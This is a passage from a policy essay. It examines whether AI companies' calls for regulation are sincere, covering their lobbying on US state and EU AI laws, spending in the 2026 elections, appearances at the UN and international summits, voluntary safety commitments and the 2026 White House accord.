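| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No law | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Law with very unequal costs | $1 | $5 | $121 | $49 |
| Law with similar costs | $4 | $5 | $81 | $64 |

In the last row, the clean firm still has an advantage over its rival but would be better off with no law. A slight lead in safety or efficiency is therefore a poor reason to expect a company to want strict rules.

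Kennard tested the idea on the 2009 climate bill, using data on 8,216 listed American companies in 276 industries. She estimated the bill's cost to each company's competitors from how much local electricity came from coal and whether coal reserves were nearby. When competitors' expected costs were one standard deviation higher, a company was about 70% more likely to lobby for the bill, relative to the usual rate. A company's own expected costs made little difference. These are correlations, and location is a crude measure of what a law will cost, but the result suggests that companies care a lot about how a law affects their rivals.

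The Colorado utility Xcel Energy opposed a renewable energy requirement that voters approved in 2004, then found that the requirement hurt its competitors' older gas plants far more than it hurt Xcel. In 2007, Xcel joined the campaign for a stricter requirement.

### Voluntary rules and the demand for law

A company can also weaken demand for a law by regulating itself. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* with separate experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. They recruited the activists with help from the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group. The researchers varied what companies were doing voluntarily to reduce environmental harm, then measured how much regulation people wanted.

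Fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, and even activists and officials, less likely to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, so an industry-wide pledge may do more to prevent a law than one company's promise.

A modest voluntary programme that begins at once may still do more good than a strict law that never passes. Voluntary measures also don't always reduce support for laws. News that companies have switched to cage-free eggs, for example, can make people more willing to support a law requiring the switch, perhaps because it draws attention to the problem.

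Facebook's archive of political advertisements shows how hard it is to tell, outside an experiment, whether a company's voluntary action prevents legislation. In April 2018 Facebook endorsed the Honest Ads Act, which would have made platforms disclose who paid for political advertisements. The next month it opened its own public archive of them. Congress never passed the bill, but most bills fail, so the archive may have had nothing to do with it.

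### Four questions to ask

The three histories suggest four questions to ask when a company says it wants regulation. The table gives rough answers for DuPont's 1986 support for a treaty, BP's support for the 2009 climate bill and Zuckerberg's 2019 article.

| Question | DuPont | BP | Facebook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who bears the cost? | All CFC producers, but small ones most, with customers paying a little more | Partly BP, though free permits would cover much of it | Facebook and its rivals, depending on rules it left vague |
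| Is a substitute ready? | Nearly, and it would sell for more | Not one as profitable as oil | No, since its advertising business relied on personal data |
| What does the company seek in private? | A slower timetable and no advantage for European rivals | Free permits, while its trade association fought the bill | Weaker privacy laws and fewer lawsuits |
| Does its support survive a specific text? | Yes | While the bill was moving, but BP left the coalition in 2010 | Sometimes, but not when Europe wrote the rules |

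The question about private aims is the most revealing and the hardest to answer in time. Haugen's documents came out more than two years after Zuckerberg's article, and historians needed longer to reconstruct DuPont's reasoning. Anyone can check whether a company supports a specific bill, but the company may have weakened the bill before endorsing it. It may also oppose a bad bill for good reasons, so a single refusal is weaker evidence than a pattern of them.

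DuPont's answers look best, even though its motives were largely commercial. Good answers make a law more likely, but they don't show that a company deserves moral authority. Environmentalists were right to work with DuPont in 1986, and they could do so without admiring it or letting it set the timetable.

### Where AI is different

Advanced AI, like CFCs, has few leading producers, which should make it easier to agree on rules. But most CFC producers were in countries willing to sign the same treaty, whereas AI companies worry that China would not stop.

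AI companies also have no substitute product to switch to. DuPont could tell governments that it needed about five years to develop one, but no AI company can say when it will know how to control superintelligence. A strict rule might force AI companies to stop with nothing better to sell, which is much more than DuPont, BP or Facebook ever asked for.

The order of events also differs. DuPont, BP and Facebook called for rules after outsiders had documented the harm, and DuPont and Facebook had already resisted regulation for years. Altman and Legg warned about AI before they had much to sell, so their early warnings are harder to explain as a defence against regulators. This argument applies less to Altman's request for licences in 2023, because by then OpenAI had a very successful product and legislators were already paying attention.

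Finally, scientists could measure ozone. DuPont had said in 1975 what evidence would make it stop producing CFCs, so three senators could hold it to that promise when the evidence arrived. Anthropic tried something similar with its safety thresholds, but found that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. The ozone layer also thinned gradually enough for governments to act before most of it was gone. If Amodei is right about how quickly AI could become dangerous, legislators may not have that much time.

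## What AI companies did when bills were proposed

In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, when Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that a licensing scheme could cover such a vast technology, Altman replied that existing models didn't need a new agency, but that the country would need one "as we head towards artificial general intelligence". Such rules would have placed little burden on OpenAI at first. But he had also asked for compulsory safety tests before deployment, a request that readers can compare with what OpenAI did when legislators wrote actual rules.

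### OpenAI in Brussels and Washington

By then OpenAI had already tried to soften the European Union's AI Act, which places strict duties, such as human oversight, on the makers of "high-risk" systems. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022. In the paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself. It objected to an amendment that would have classed systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if people could mistake their output for a human's. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

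In June 2023, the European Parliament approved a version of the AI Act that left out the amendment and gave general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to loosen the Act, so OpenAI's lobbying probably wasn't the only reason for the changes.

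Some of these requests were reasonable. A model that drafts a job description doesn't decide who gets the job, and OpenAI wanted to make urgent safety fixes without waiting for officials to assess them. The paper predates Altman's Senate testimony by eight months, so he wasn't asking for rules in public while sending it in private. But later in May 2023 he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, then withdrew the threat. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but resisted proposals to make them the legal minimum.

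Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. He wrote in his testimony that "OpenAI is not a normal company and never will be" (Altman, 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*). When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI, Altman said, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

Cruz's question was loaded, and few people would defend heavy-handed regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He thought some policy was good but had become more afraid that it could go too far. He also doubted that the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set AI standards, though the other three witnesses, including Microsoft's Brad Smith, said it did. Altman preferred that the industry work out the standards and a government body adopt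 them.

He compared AI to air travel, where passengers trust a plane without testing it themselves. The comparison is odd because he opposes prior approval, and regulators certify an aircraft's design before an airline can sell seats on it.

The reasons for the change were most likely political and commercial, because AI had not become less dangerous since 2023. The senators of 2023 wanted to restrict AI, while the Republicans who ran the 2025 hearing wanted to beat China. OpenAI also had more to lose, with more than 500 million people using ChatGPT every week.

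### Four fights over state laws

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the first serious American attempt to regulate frontier models. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and allowed the state to sue them. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), Marc Andreessen's investment firm, wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead. The table shows how frontier developers responded to this bill and three later proposals.

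| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, Meta and xAI | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Asked for a milder version, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Opposed it and wanted federal rules instead | Google and Meta opposed it. Musk said California should probably pass it | The legislature passed a milder version, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
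| SB 53, California (2025) | Proposed an early version of its small-company exemption and endorsed it | Asked Newsom to count European or federal commitments as compliance | Meta lobbied against it | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | A co-founder first called it too broad. The company later supported it | Welcomed the final version | An industry group that includes Meta campaigned against it | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes |
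| Ten-year federal freeze on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed it and wanted a federal transparency standard | Had asked the White House in March to override state laws | Lobbyists for Google and Meta pressed for it, the Financial Times reported | The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 |

Anthropic weakened SB 1047 but gave it more support than OpenAI, Google or Meta did. Fortune (2024) reported that legislators dropped a planned state regulator. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with an easier duty to take "reasonable care". According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, many of the amendments followed Anthropic's suggestions. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and the version it had wanted. It thought the bill's benefits likely outweighed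 its costs but added that "we are not certain of this".

OpenAI's main objection to SB 1047 was that Congress, not California, should write such rules. But OpenAI did not go on to ask Congress for equally strong ones. Its March 2025 proposal to the White House combined protection from state laws with voluntary cooperation, and two months later Altman opposed a federal requirement for prior approval. SB 1047 did not require prior approval, so he didn't strictly contradict himself, but the appeal to Congress looks more like a way to avoid the bill than a preference about who should pass it.

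After the veto, Wiener wrote SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. A press release from the California State Senate describes the bill as putting into law what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to do. Anthropic therefore gave up little by supporting it, and Meta and OpenAI look worse for resisting it. The law still has some value, because a company can rewrite a voluntary policy, as Anthropic did five months after Newsom signed SB 53.

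*How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) notes that start-ups dispute whether the $500 million revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act spare them in practice. They could be right, since large customers may demand the same paperwork from every supplier, but that would be a much smaller burden than complying with the laws themselves.

The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act went further than California's SB 53, because it would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The changes Hochul negotiated removed that ban and brought the law closer to SB 53. The fact that OpenAI welcomed the final version is therefore weak evidence that it supports strict rules.

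Anthropic's opposition to the federal freeze is more telling, because a company that wanted to put off regulation should have welcomed ten years without state laws. *In 10 years, all bets are off* quotes a newspaper article in which Amodei called the freeze "far too blunt an instrument". He asked for a national transparency standard instead. That was also a modest request. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published the kind of policies he had in mind.

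### Anthropic's growing requests

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for much stronger regulation than the transparency laws it had first supported. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that the government should treat frontier models as it treats aircraft, with the power to block or reverse a release. He defends having started with transparency because detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He thinks there is now enough evidence to justify binding rules, especially the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview.

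Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the rules only to developers whose models use more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training and who have either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The financial thresholds would exempt a small company with a powerful model until it grew.

The power to block a model would cover only biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. It would not directly address discrimination or deepfakes, which some critics care about most, though Anthropic would let states keep regulating other harms. The Decoder reported that companies would also have to use an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and that a rating and assignment system would stop them from picking a lenient one. Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its current evaluators, so it would need a different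 evaluator to meet its own standard.

The proposal is stricter than the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed. In 2024 Anthropic wanted California to drop the new regulator and sue mainly after a disaster. Two years later it wanted officials to be able to stop a model before release. Mythos is a plausible reason for the change, but Wiener could fairly reply that the state would have been better prepared if Anthropic had supported his original bill.

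OpenAI published its own federal blueprint that month. It included evaluations for severe risks and a stronger role for the government's AI testing centre, which differed greatly from Altman's 2025 testimony. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint lists duties without saying that they must be carried out in sequence or what must be in place first. A law could therefore contain everything OpenAI asked for and still take years to have much effect.

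In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Parekh summarises what each would require and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table's last column is a judgment about who would have to change most.

| Principle | What the law would require | Who would feel it most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally | Rivals that publish less than Anthropic |
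| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or internal training | Whichever company leads |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | Rivals, since Anthropic already has them |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model can help to improve the next one | Anthropic, as long as it leads |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past set levels of capability without matching gains in safety | The leader, and any company with weak safeguards |

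The speed limit would probably constrain Anthropic more than its rivals, because the company is ahead and depends heavily on its own models to build better ones. A wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of its lead. The effect would depend largely on which models the wait covers. If it applied only to models that beat everyone else's, a rival could catch up while Anthropic waited. If it applied to every big improvement on a company's own last model, it would slow followers as well.

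Häggström supposes that once AI starts improving itself, it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits would then total 84 days. The waits Amodei wants the law to require would total 12 to 18 months, although the real delay would be much shorter because other research would continue.

The fifth principle is also awkward for Anthropic, because the company is asking for a law that would hold every developer to something like the pause commitment that Anthropic found too hard to keep alone and dropped in February.

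Amodei wants states to be able to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits when they fail to take reasonable care. A company looking for a friendly regulator would normally avoid attaching these two conditions. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the essay, strongly agrees with both. Amodei's other requests, such as tighter controls on chip sales to China, are easier on Anthropic. Those controls would mainly hurt Chinese developers and chipmakers like Nvidia.

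### Spending on the 2026 elections

Companies and their executives also spent money to influence who would be elected to vote on these laws. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

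The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections, though the gift may free other donors' money for campaigns.

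The two networks spent more than $21 million on the candidacy of Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the race was a poor warning to other legislators, if Leading the Future meant it as one. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

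Its largest bet in a competitive November race also failed. It spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First had mixed results. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the group spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 to help an Alabama Republican in a primary, but that candidate lost in November.

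These results are weak evidence of how persuasive either side was. Democrats did well across the country, and most of the Republicans backed by either network in close races lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the results partly to anger about data centres, which neither network had caused. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

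### Research on how the companies influence policy

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials think about, and 13 described direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. This worry is closer to that of critics on the left than to David Sacks's complaint about too much regulation. The interviews can show which methods experts notice, but not how often those methods work.

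Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing technical standards for Europe's AI Act came from companies or consultancies. Altman recommended a similar arrangement to the Senate, in which industry writes the standards and government adopts them.

Super PACs like Leading the Future, which Rick Claypool of Public Citizen has studied, copy a method from the cryptocurrency industry. They build a very large fund, punish a few candidates who favour regulation and reward allies in both parties. The threat of punishment can work even when little of the money reaches close races. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October.

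### Whose record fits the strategic reading

AI developers differ in whether they would pay the costs of regulation, whether they are ready to comply, what they seek in private and whether they support an actual bill.

OpenAI's record up to 2025 fits the strategic reading best, especially the charge that it was postponing rules. It asked for licences that would apply to future systems, sought exemptions from a law that would apply to current ones, and became more supportive of the RAISE Act after Hochul weakened it. OpenAI may not have planned much of this. Its position has also followed the political mood in Washington, which would explain the 2026 blueprint too. Brockman made his donations personally, but he was president of a company that had asked for regulation, and he was paying to defeat a legislator who had written AI regulation.

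Google is harder to judge. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, warns about extreme risks while Google lobbies against laws meant to reduce them. This could be strategy, or he may not control Google's lobbyists. Meta mostly opposed these laws, but it had never claimed to want them, so this was ordinary lobbying with little hypocrisy. Musk's support for SB 1047 counts slightly in his favour because the bill would have covered his company xAI, but he gave that support in a single social media post, which took little effort.

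Anthropic continued to support regulation when several specific bills were proposed, which doesn't fit the charge that it wanted to postpone regulation. Its record is still consistent with a milder claim that its support was strategic. Anthropic helped to soften the strictest bill, and the laws it endorsed mostly required things it already did, so it was readier to comply than some rivals. Its private aims are also less well documented than OpenAI's, because no journalist has published an Anthropic document equivalent to OpenAI's European paper.

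The speed limit will be a better test because it would cost Anthropic more than any law it has supported. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which gives such a bill a better chance of a hearing. If legislators propose a 90-day wait while Anthropic is still ahead, its lobbyists will have to decide whether to defend that length or ask for a shorter one.

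## AI executives at the United Nations, summits and the White House

A legislature has to hear from the companies it regulates, whether or not it respects them. The United Nations and foreign governments have more choice about whom to invite, so how they treat AI executives is better evidence of whether states accept the companies' claim to moral authority.

### Jack Clark at the Security Council

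On 18 July 2023 Anthropic's Jack Clark spoke by video to the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. Britain, which held the Council's presidency that month, organised the meeting. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described it as one of the presidency's signature events. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired the meeting, and the other briefers were António Guterres and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

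The Council's rules let it invite outsiders it considers "competent" to give it information, which is a test of expertise rather than virtue. The UK government's *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation* presented the session as leading up to the AI safety summit Britain would host that autumn. Clark was also useful to Britain, because a company founder who admitted the dangers made that summit look necessary.

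Clark was concerned that people can misuse AI and that its behaviour is hard to predict, according to the summary in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*. A model that improves understanding of biology can also help someone build a biological weapon, and people find unanticipated uses for a system. He concluded that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors". Down To Earth's *We cannot leave AI safety in hands of tech giants* reported that he wanted the international community to develop ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities and safety flaws.

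The headline *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (ClickOrlando, 2023) made Clark sound more radical than he was. His use of "solely" showed that he was asking governments to join in, not to take over.

The countries agreed less than Glenn (2023) suggested in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*, which reported that essentially all of them wanted an international system. Russia's representative doubted that the Council should be discussing AI at all, and China's wanted countries to stay free to make their own rules. The Council made no decision. Guterres had backed an international agency a month earlier, so Clark probably supported existing views more than he changed any.

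In December 2024, when the United States held the Security Council's presidency, the Council heard from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks fears of extinction are misguided. LeCun and Clark disagreed about the danger and worked for companies with very different reputations for caution, but both had knowledge of frontier models.

### Four summits

Company representatives also attended a series of international AI summits. The table shows how each one worked.

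| Summit | Format | What the companies did | Who was missing or refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | Two days of closed talks among governments, companies, researchers and a few campaigners | Agreed that governments should help to test new models | China, which took no part in the second day's talks on testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders met by video and ministers in person | Sixteen companies signed safety commitments | China did not sign the governments' statements, though the Chinese company Zhipu signed the companies' commitments |
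| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 participants from about 100 countries | Gave speeches and announced investments | The United States and Britain, which refused to sign the declaration |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A leaders' meeting alongside a huge public trade fair | Promised to share usage statistics and to test models in more languages | Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who cancelled |

The companies had most influence at Bletchley Park, where executives sat in small meetings with heads of government and Rishi Sunak finished by interviewing Elon Musk on stage. More than a hundred trade unions, rights groups and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit was a missed opportunity because it marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They had a point about the guest list. Although the companies could speak about what their models might do in future, unions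 would have known more about how AI was already affecting their members.

The testing agreement was slow to take effect. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading laboratory that had given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything close to pre-release access. Clark, who had asked the Security Council for government testing nine months earlier, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June. Clark's two statements are compatible, since a person can sincerely propose something and then find it hard to carry out. But they show how much government testing depends on a company's cooperation when no law requires it.

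By the time of the Paris summit, the American government no longer welcomed AI companies' requests for rules. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, a government should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Moral authority is supposed to overcome this suspicion. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity because it paid too little attention to the speed and risks of AI, but no government changed its position in response.

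At the New Delhi summit, Altman said that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, an idea he had supported since 2023. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as Common Dreams (2026) reported. He argued that bureaucracy and centralised control would hold back adoption. The United States still joined more than 80 other countries in endorsing the summit's declaration, which contained no binding commitments.

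Altman was asking for more international oversight than his own government would consider, and the administration followed its own preference. If Altman had moral authority over the administration, one would expect to see it in this case, because deferring to him would have meant acting against that preference.

### Countries outside the talks

Guterres told the New Delhi summit that the future of AI should not be left to "the whims of a few billionaires". He also argued that AI crosses borders and that no nation can fully understand its effects alone, according to Common Dreams. He wants the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI to give every country facts it can trust. Earlier that month the General Assembly had appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Assembly had also created a yearly dialogue on AI governance, which governments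 run and companies can join. Its first session was set for Geneva in July 2026.

Many countries preferred governing AI through the United Nations because they had no part in the main efforts outside it. In 2024, a UN advisory body examined seven of those efforts and found that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, belonged to none of them, while seven countries belonged to all of them.

These governments were objecting to rich countries at least as much as to companies, and many wanted more AI on better terms. India chose impact rather than safety as the theme of its summit, and OpenAI used the week to announce a data centre partnership with the Indian conglomerate Tata. A minister who wants data centres and models that work in Hindi has good reason to invite Altman, whatever the minister thinks of OpenAI's mission. But the vote on the panel is some evidence that most governments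 didn't trust the companies to speak for humanity, because if they had, they would have had less need for a source of facts that the companies didn't control.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023, three days after Clark's briefing. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to:

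- test their systems before release, partly through independent experts
- share information about managing risks with each other, governments and researchers
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft
- help outsiders find and report weaknesses
- develop ways to tell users when content is AI-generated
- report publicly on what their systems can do and where they fall short
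- give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination
- build AI that helps with major problems, such as cancer and climate change

Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored all 16 against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises, with points for behaviour each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%.

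The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of them scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. A company that protected its weights perfectly but disclosed nothing would also have scored zero, so this result doesn't show that eleven companies had left their models unguarded. Some secrecy about security is sensible. But the public gains very little from a promise that no outsider can check, and a company can say which standard it meets, or let an outsider confirm it, without helping a thief.

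OpenAI's first place is also a reason for caution about treating these scores as a measure of principle, because the company never gave its safety team the computing power it had promised. It may have ranked first simply because it was better than the others at publishing documents.

The promise to label AI content shows how a company can keep to the wording of a commitment while avoiding the part that could lose it users. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had built a tool that could identify ChatGPT's text almost perfectly but had not released it. Nearly a third of ChatGPT users surveyed had told the company they would use it less if it marked their text and a rival's product didn't. OpenAI also worried that people would get around the tool and that it would be unfair to people writing in a second language. OpenAI did not break the 2023 commitment, because its full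 text covered only audio and images.

The Seoul commitments were more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining which levels of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below them. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted 12 of the 20 that had published such a policy, including xAI, whose policy was only a draft.

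At Seoul the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. That is harder than publishing a framework. Anthropic's safety policy contained a similar rule until the company removed it in February 2026. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text left each company to set and revise its thresholds. Still, it is hard to see how a company can keep the Seoul promise if it won't commit to stopping.

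Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published details of its safety testing only weeks later, and 60 British legislators accused it of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting the commitments, and no one was responsible for settling the dispute.

### The White House accord

By 2026 the American government had gone back to asking for voluntary promises. In August a White House meeting between officials and the leading companies produced a voluntary framework for frontier models, but the government kept the text private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy.

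The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump had ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" that day. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it recommends for any company training frontier models:

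- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people

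The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The auditors' findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers gives them to the government or the public. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds enough votes to replace the directors, including any on the independent committee.

Much of the 2026 accord was familiar, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already promised internal and external testing in 2023. The clearest addition was the board committee. The political setting had changed more than the promises. Biden's officials had presented the 2023 commitments as a step towards an executive order and legislation. On the day of the 2026 accord, Trump said he would never "stifle" the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

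Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice meant that nobody could enforce it. It had no penalties and at first no timetable. A moral obligation can still restrain a company if people can see the company break it and will think worse of the company for doing so. The lack of public reports is therefore more serious than the lack of fines.

In early December Trump's AI task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its controls, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards in place. The companies "will aim" to hold the board committee's review by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points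 out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline and not receive its auditor's findings until years later.

People close to the accord disagreed about its purpose. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) took this to mean that Sacks considered the matter finished. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". The text allows both readings because it contains a statement that laws might eventually make sense but no request for any. Zuckerberg also called the accord "a start", so the phrase alone reveals little. But Amodei asked for binding legislation two months later, which gives his version more weight.

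The White House accord that Amodei signed contains the sentence "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Signing it was a concession, because his co-founder had told the Security Council three years earlier that this arrangement was not good enough.

### Why executives were in the room

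The companies' knowledge and control of the technology would explain most of the invitations, so most of them don't show moral deference. The Biden White House described Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which it met in May 2023, as companies "at the forefront of AI innovation". It chose them for their position in the field and reminded them of their responsibilities.

Inflection's history supports the same conclusion. It was a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, and one of the seven companies at the White House in July 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff. Inflection kept its legal form and its promises, but it no longer trained leading models and was not among the companies that signed in 2026.

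The accord's origin is even harder to reconcile with moral authority. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he discussed it with Huang and circulated a draft, and that Huang gathered support among the guests. Zuckerberg had stayed out of the extinction statement, and both men had played down the risk of runaway AI that month. So the chief executives who had claimed the least moral standing did the most to shape the American government's main response to the danger, and Amodei, who had claimed the most, signed their accord.

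Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign, which suggests that Zuckerberg's personal persuasion was limited too. Amodei's standing among the executives was no higher. In the closed room, Huang and others pressed him to explain why he warned the public about extreme scenarios, and he did not back down, according to Maariv's *החיוכים בחוץ, המחלוקת בפנים*.

Amodei had a private dinner with Trump in September, though Trump has rejected the safeguards he asks for, CBS News reported in *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Seven months earlier, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Officials who distrust Amodei's motives still have to deal with Anthropic because it makes the leading model.

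Trump was willing to let the companies police themselves because he agreed with those that wanted this, not because he deferred to them. He was relying on their good faith, but he had opposed regulation long before the lunch, and he extended the same trust to all six companies, whatever their records.

Moral standing may have mattered somewhat more in 2023. Britain could have asked Google or Microsoft to brief the Security Council, but it chose Anthropic, a much smaller company known mainly for caution. Clark's admission that private companies should not develop AI alone would have been less striking from a firm with no safety mission. Anthropic's reputation helped it get a hearing, but the governments that listened then acted roughly in line with the interests they already had.

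## Measured trust in AI companies

Few Americans want AI companies to have the final say on AI safety, and even fewer think the companies propose regulation mainly to protect the public. Many more trust the companies' products. News reports often group these findings under "trust in AI", although people can trust a company in at least three ways.

A driver might think her mechanic is honest but clumsy, or skilled but likely to overcharge her. Even if she thinks he is both honest and skilled, she won't let him decide whether she should sell the car. Similarly, people can believe that an AI company is well-intentioned and competent without accepting that it has a right to decide for them.

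The polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about all three on 18 and 19 June 2026. The table shows some of the wording and results from its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026).

| Kind of trust | Statement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence, at least of the products | "I trust AI tools to give me accurate information" | 45% agreed and 55% disagreed |
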